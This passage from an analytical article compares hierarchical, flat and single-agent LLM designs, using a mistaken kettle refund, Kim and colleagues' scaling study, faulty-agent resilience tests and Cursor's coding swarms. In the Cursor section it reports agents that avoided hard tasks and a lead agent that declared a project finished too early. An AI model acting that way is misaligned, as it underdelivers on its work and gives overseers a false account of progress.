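The verdict "refund allowed" depends on the date, so the software withdraws it. If a guarantee also entitled the customer to a refund, the software could keep the verdict.

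The method depends on complete links, which agents don't reliably record. Suppose the verdict cites the date, the payment cites the verdict, the email cites the payment, and the software captures each link 90 percent of the time. A search that starts from the date must follow all three links, so it finds the email in only 0.9³ = 73 percent of cases. Step 3 is also harder with language models than with logical rules. An agent's stated reasons may not be the ones that mattered, so the surest way to find out whether the verdict still holds is to have the policy worker decide again from the corrected record.

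### When the money has gone

Withdrawing an entry doesn't reverse a payment. Databases often avoid this problem with transactions, in which either all the changes take effect or none do (atomicity), and nobody else sees a half-finished result (isolation). A refund case can't use such a transaction because the money may reach the customer before the last agent has finished.

The saga, an alternative from database research, splits a long job into steps that take effect immediately and gives each step a compensating action that counteracts it. If the third step fails, the software compensates for the second and then the first. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this approach to LLM agents and adds independent validation and a record of the context. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the result as giving up strict atomicity and isolation but keeping an orderly way to roll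 back.

Xie and colleagues cite SagaLLM's example of a travel plan in which parallel bookings conflict after an airline cancels a flight. If the agents have no shared rollback, the hotel agent might keep a room booked for a night when the traveller can no longer get there. With a saga, cancelling the flight would also trigger the compensating action for the hotel booking.

A cancelled flight is easy to notice, but every step of the mistaken refund succeeded, so compensation can't begin until a validator or a person rejects the date. The compensating actions can also fail or run twice, so they need the same protection against duplicates as the original payment.

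### Undoing the refund

Suppose an employee finds the card payment of 9 April a week after the refund. The trace leads from the email to the payment, from there to the verdict, and then to the billing worker's report, where 09/04/2026 became 4 September. The order record, the order number and the customer's complaint don't depend on the mistake, so they can stay. The rest looks like this:

| What relied on 4 September | Can the shop reverse it? | What it can do |
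|---|---|---|
| Date in the case record | Yes | Add 9 April as the replacement and keep the old entry visible |
| Policy worker's verdict | Yes | Withdraw it and have the worker decide again |
| Supervisor's plan | Yes | Start a new conversation from the corrected record |
| Payment | Perhaps | Ask the customer to return the money |
| Email the customer has read | No | Send a correction |
| Customer's purchase of a new kettle | No | Apologise, or let the customer keep the refund |

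Software can do most of the work in the first three rows, but a person should probably decide about the others. Demanding the money back may take staff time and lose goodwill that together are worth more to the shop than the kettle. Holding each payment for a day would let the shop cancel it without the customer's cooperation if an error surfaced quickly, but it would not have helped here.

The billing worker may have misread other dates too. Swapping the day and month turns 132 of the 365 dates in a year into a different valid date, so a little over a third of orders could be affected if purchases are spread evenly. The shop should recheck those cases, including the ones where it refused a refund. If another customer bought a kettle on 4 September, the record would show 04/09/2026. The same misreading would have turned that into 9 April, and the customer would have been wrongly refused a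 refund.

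## When is a hierarchy better than a flat team or a single agent?

Supervisors, gates and structured handoffs require extra model calls, and the shop could avoid most of those calls by giving the whole refund case to one agent. Which structure is better depends heavily on the task. In the largest controlled comparison, a hierarchy's success rate was 80.8 percent higher than a single agent's on financial analysis but only half as high on a planning game.

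### Five structures on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure. They compared five structures:

- a single agent
- an independent team, in which three agents work separately and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them
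- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds
- a decentralised team, in which three agents debate for three rounds
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator but also lets the workers message each other

The centralised team is the hierarchy and the decentralised team is the flat alternative. The researchers kept the prompts and tools the same. They also aimed to match total budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so that no structure could do better just by using more tokens.

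The table shows the percentage change in success rate from the single agent to each team. On financial analysis, for example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
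| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

A question about a merger can be split among several workers. One can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these one after another and tends to stop early. Crafting an item in Minecraft can't be usefully split this way. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. The centralised team gave one worker the recipe, which takes a moment to look up, and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third worker's job was necessary.

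Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3 percent, so always choosing a team would have gained nothing. The hierarchy did better than the flat team on financial analysis and slightly better on software repair, but worse on the other four benchmarks. The software and command-line results are rough because each comes from only 20 tasks per model and structure.

I would be cautious about the matched budgets too.

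According to the paper's appendix, a single agent can take 10 steps, while a centralised team can take up to 45 worker steps (three workers with three steps each, for five rounds). The paper's efficiency figures also imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents for almost the same success rate. If the teams did have more compute, the comparison unfairly favours them.

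### What do 17.2 and 4.4 measure?

The paper's best-known figures are for error amplification: 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The last column below instead compares failure rates, calculated from the average success rates.

| Structure | Average success | Turns per task | Extra turns | Error amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
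| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Single agents failed 53.4 percent of the time and independent teams 63.0 percent, or 1.18 times as often. Centralised teams, which are hierarchical, failed 53.7 percent of the time, about as often as single agents (a ratio of 1.01). Independent teams could not have failed 17 times as often as single agents, because even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often.

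The amplification figures come from execution traces, the logs of what agents did during a run. Kim and colleagues describe the figures as an estimate of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The figure of 17.2 for independent agents is still odd, because those agents don't coordinate and the paper reports a coordination failure rate of zero for them.

Nor can the detection-rate model that Banu compares with these figures explain them. For a job with *n* unchecked parts, each wrong with probability *p*, the model gives an amplification of

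[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] / *p* ≤ *n*

The limit holds because the chance that at least one part is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, *np*. The independent teams had three agents, so the figure can be at most 3 in the model, and any checking would lower it. The ratio of 4.4 to 17.2 therefore doesn't show that a supervisor catches 74 percent of errors.

Kim and colleagues also ran a regression to find which properties of a system predict its success. Amplification was not a significant predictor by itself (*p* = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (*p* = 0.332). Its negative interaction with single-agent success was significant (*p* = 0.022), but would not be after correcting for the 19 effects they tested. The regression is a weak test of amplification because it gives each structure one amplification value for all six benchmarks, and with only five structures it can't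 properly separate amplification from overhead, efficiency or team size.

The paper's breakdown of errors is more informative about containment. Agents left out information they needed at a rate of 8.3 percent in centralised teams, 11.2 percent in decentralised teams and 24.1 percent in independent teams. Contradictions were also rarest in centralised teams. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4 percent against 1.8 percent for centralised teams, so adding direct links between workers seems to have created new problems. An orchestrator may well remove some kinds of error, but on average these teams completed no more tasks than a single agent.

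### Is there a 45 percent rule?

Kim and colleagues suggest that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. The figure comes from two coefficients in the regression. If *b* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimated effect of a larger team is

0.040 − 0.236*b*

This reaches zero at *b* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent.

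The threshold is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 is also uncertain. Its *p*-value is 0.004 in the basic analysis, but 0.084 after correction for multiple tests and 0.105 after allowing for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

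Kim and colleagues call this saturation their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes both corrections is the one for single-agent success alone. It shows that teams do better on tasks that are also easier for one agent, not that the benefit of a team shrinks.

They report that the rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. Their figures give this count if one compares the single agent with the best of the four teams. That comparison favours the rule, because the best of four noisy scores will often beat a low single-agent score by luck. Several of the differences are one task in 20.

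Some results are exceptions to these averages. Decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already completed 62.9 percent of office tasks, while centralised teams did worse than a single agent that completed only 34.4 percent of command-line tasks. A low single-agent score leaves room for improvement, but the work must also be easy to divide among agents.

The full regression picked the best structure for 87 percent of held-out combinations. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For all three, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best at web research. A developer would learn more from running both designs on a sample of the shop's own cases.

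### When one agent is faulty

An average success rate doesn't show how well a team copes when one agent makes errors. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* tested two existing systems for each of three structures, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers made one agent faulty at a time by changing its role description or altering its messages.

The loss was 5.5 percent for hierarchies, 10.5 percent for flat teams and 23.7 percent for linear teams. But the paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for hierarchies, which don't match its abstract or results.

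Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several agents' answers to the same question. One of the two hierarchical systems, for instance, has two debaters and a judge. The 5.5 percent figure therefore probably reflects redundancy more than having a supervisor. In the refund system, only the billing worker reports the purchase date, so the supervisor has nothing to compare it with.

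The faulty agent in the main tests was also a debater or problem-solver, never the judge. When the researchers made more senior agents faulty in two non-hierarchical systems, performance fell further. In MetaGPT's programming tests, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Xie and colleagues similarly found that errors planted at a hub spread much further than errors planted at a worker.

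Faulty agents lowered scores by 22.6 percent in programming and 9.9 percent in maths, but only by about 5 percent in translation and in judging texts. A small mistake can break a program, while a translation with one poor phrase still scores fairly well.

Extra checks offset most of a linear team's weakness. A faulty agent cut the team's programming score from 76.2 to 43.3, but the score recovered to 75.0 when the researchers told every agent to challenge what it received and added an inspector to correct messages. A developer with a working linear team might therefore do better to add checks than to rebuild it as a hierarchy.

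Zhou and colleagues found the opposite ranking for communication faults, with their flat workflow performing far better than the hierarchy. In both studies, the structure that coped best had a backup for what the fault had damaged. Zhou and colleagues' flat workflow had a second route for the evidence, and the hierarchies in Huang and colleagues' tests had a second answer.

### Anthropic and Cognition disagree

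In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a lead agent that plans a search and starts several subagents to run it in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, this system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. Anthropic attributed the benefit mainly to using enough tokens on the problem. Its multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, so the test probably did not compare the two at equal token use.

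Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, advised most developers not to build multi-agent systems. In an interview on jxnl.co (2025), Walden Yan of Cognition explained that every action contains small unstated decisions, such as a coding style or the format of a function's input. When two agents work in parallel, neither sees the other's decisions, so the finished pieces may not fit together. Yan's remedy was to give each subagent everything the main agent had seen, including the full history of its actions. This doesn't help with decisions that two agents make at the same time.

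harryfloyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, argues that both companies were right about their own work. A search for the board members of many companies consists of separate look-ups, and a mistake about one company doesn't affect the next. Parts of a program depend on each other's design. Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation reasonably well, with large gains in financial research and small losses in software repair, though their teams gained little at web research.

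Cognition has since moved part of the way towards Anthropic's position. In April 2026 it announced that it had put a few multi-agent designs into Devin, and it now says that a "narrower class" of such systems works, in which several agents may contribute ideas but only one writes (Cognition, 2026). ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the designs, which include a separate agent that reviews code, a small model that consults a larger one on hard questions, and a manager that delegates to other agents. The review agent finds about two bugs per proposed change, and 58 percent of them are severe. These figures show that a second reader is useful, but not whether a single agent with the same budget would have found as many bugs.

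Anthropic has become more cautious, as its October 2026 advice on folding subagents back into the main agent shows. The two companies now differ much less than they did in 2025. Both accept extra agents that read, search or review. The remaining risk comes mostly from letting several agents make connected decisions.

### How Cursor arrived at a hierarchy

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, began with a flat team of agents and gave it up. The agents had equal rank, chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file with a lock. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Replacing the lock with a check for outdated writes was more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and took no responsibility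 for the whole project.

Cursor's hierarchies also had problems. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that a version with one planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge could go no faster than its slowest worker. Cursor then gave planning and supervision to a single lead agent, which had so many duties that it stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too early.

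In the design that worked, a main planner writes no code and can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker has its own copy of the code, doesn't communicate with other agents, and returns one written handoff with its results, concerns and any departures from the task. The system ran for a week on a web browser project and peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour.

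Cursor also removed a gate, an "integrator" agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors was just as slow, because one small mistake stopped the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Cursor now accepts a small, steady rate of errors and suggests a final clean-up before release. This is sensible for code that nobody uses yet, since a compiler or a test will expose many of the mistakes and another agent can repair them. A shop can't handle refunds this way, because it would have already paid out the money before the clean-up.

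In July 2026 Cursor tested a new version of its agent swarm by having it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from the 835-page manual alone. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that after four hours the new version scored 73 to 85 percent on a hidden set of tests, compared with 11 to 77 percent for the old one. Every configuration of the new version later reached 100 percent.

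The old system's planners sometimes unknowingly built the same thing twice in different ways. With one model, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000. Cursor now requires planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two branches of the hierarchy decide the same question. Planners record decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision links back to it. These rules address the hidden choices Yan warned about, but both systems were hierarchies, so the test doesn't show that a hierarchy beats a single agent.

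### What a hierarchy costs

The SQLite runs show how much the choice of models affects the bill:

| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

The Decoder calls the runs with one model "solo", but they still had separate planners and workers. Workers used at least 69 percent of the tokens in every run, so a cheaper worker model saved the most money. In the cheapest run, the planner accounted for two thirds of the cost despite using a small share of the tokens.

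Kim and colleagues' results are a reason not to choose worker models on price alone, since weak workers can lower the success rate. In web research, GPT-5 directing GPT-5 nano workers succeeded on 19 percent of tasks, compared with 34 percent when GPT-5 filled every role. GPT-5 nano directing GPT-5 workers succeeded on 21 percent. Cursor's cheap workers could follow the plan, probably because their model, Composer 2.5, performs at about the level of GPT-5.5 on benchmarks.

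Larger teams also need many more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The larger figures are rough because the curve is based on averages for only a few structures. Still, with a fixed budget, each additional agent clearly leaves less for the other agents' reasoning.

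A hierarchy can finish sooner than a single agent despite taking more turns, because its workers can run at the same time. The saving depends on how much of the job has to happen in order. Suppose three look-ups take 20 seconds each, and a hierarchy adds 15 seconds to plan the work and combine the results. A single agent needs 60 seconds, and a hierarchy that runs the look-ups in parallel needs 35. If each look-up depends on the one before, the hierarchy needs 75 seconds. One blocked task can also hold up all the agents, a point made in UT Austin slides about an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler.

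### Do stronger models still benefit?

The better a single agent performs, the less a team can improve on it. If an agent succeeds 35 percent of the time, a perfect team could raise that rate by 186 percent, but if it succeeds 80 percent of the time, a team could raise it by at most 25 percent. Kim and colleagues' software results fit this pattern. A centralised team raised GPT-5 nano's score from 5 to 35 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 75 to 70 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 80 to 75 percent. Each score is based on 20 tasks, so each of those two drops is a difference of one task.

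On harder work, newer models still gained from teams. These are the results for web research:

| Model | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

All three models have the same score on a general index of capability, yet the one that did best alone gained least. The gain probably depends more on how hard the particular task is for the model than on how strong the model is in general. People also tend to give better models harder tasks, so the benefit may move to new work instead of disappearing.

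Better models can also improve agent teams. Cursor told Fortune (2026) that its large agent teams had become practical partly because models now stay coherent for longer. Epoch AI expects developers to stop assigning fixed roles and to rely on models trained to start and coordinate copies of themselves as needed. If the model chose the team's structure during the run, the developer couldn't map it beforehand, so it would be harder to predict how far an error could spread.

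There is still little evidence on the newest models. Cursor's July test used strong recent models but had no single-agent baseline, and Kim and colleagues' controlled tests only go up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Their 45 percent threshold may not apply to newer models.

### One agent for the refund?

The refund looks more like the Minecraft task than the financial one. The policy worker can't start until it has the purchase date, and the payment has to wait for the verdict, so the agents can do very little in parallel. A single agent would also have the original 09/04/2026 in its context throughout, with no handoff to remove it.

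The cost of the extra tokens hardly matters for a case like this. If a single agent costs 1p per case and a hierarchy costs four times as much, the hierarchy breaks even if it prevents one mistaken £40 refund in about 1,300 cases. But a supervisor that receives only "4 September" may not prevent that many. A single agent, plus a program that checks its date against the card payment before any refund is sent, would probably be cheaper and safer. The payment function should still have fixed limits, because a single agent that handles the whole case would otherwise have access to everything.

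A fraud investigation would be a better use for the hierarchy. If the shop suspects that one person is behind 200 refund requests from different accounts, workers can examine the accounts in parallel and a supervisor can compare their reports. One misread date would affect only one of the 200 accounts, unless the workers all misread dates in the same way.
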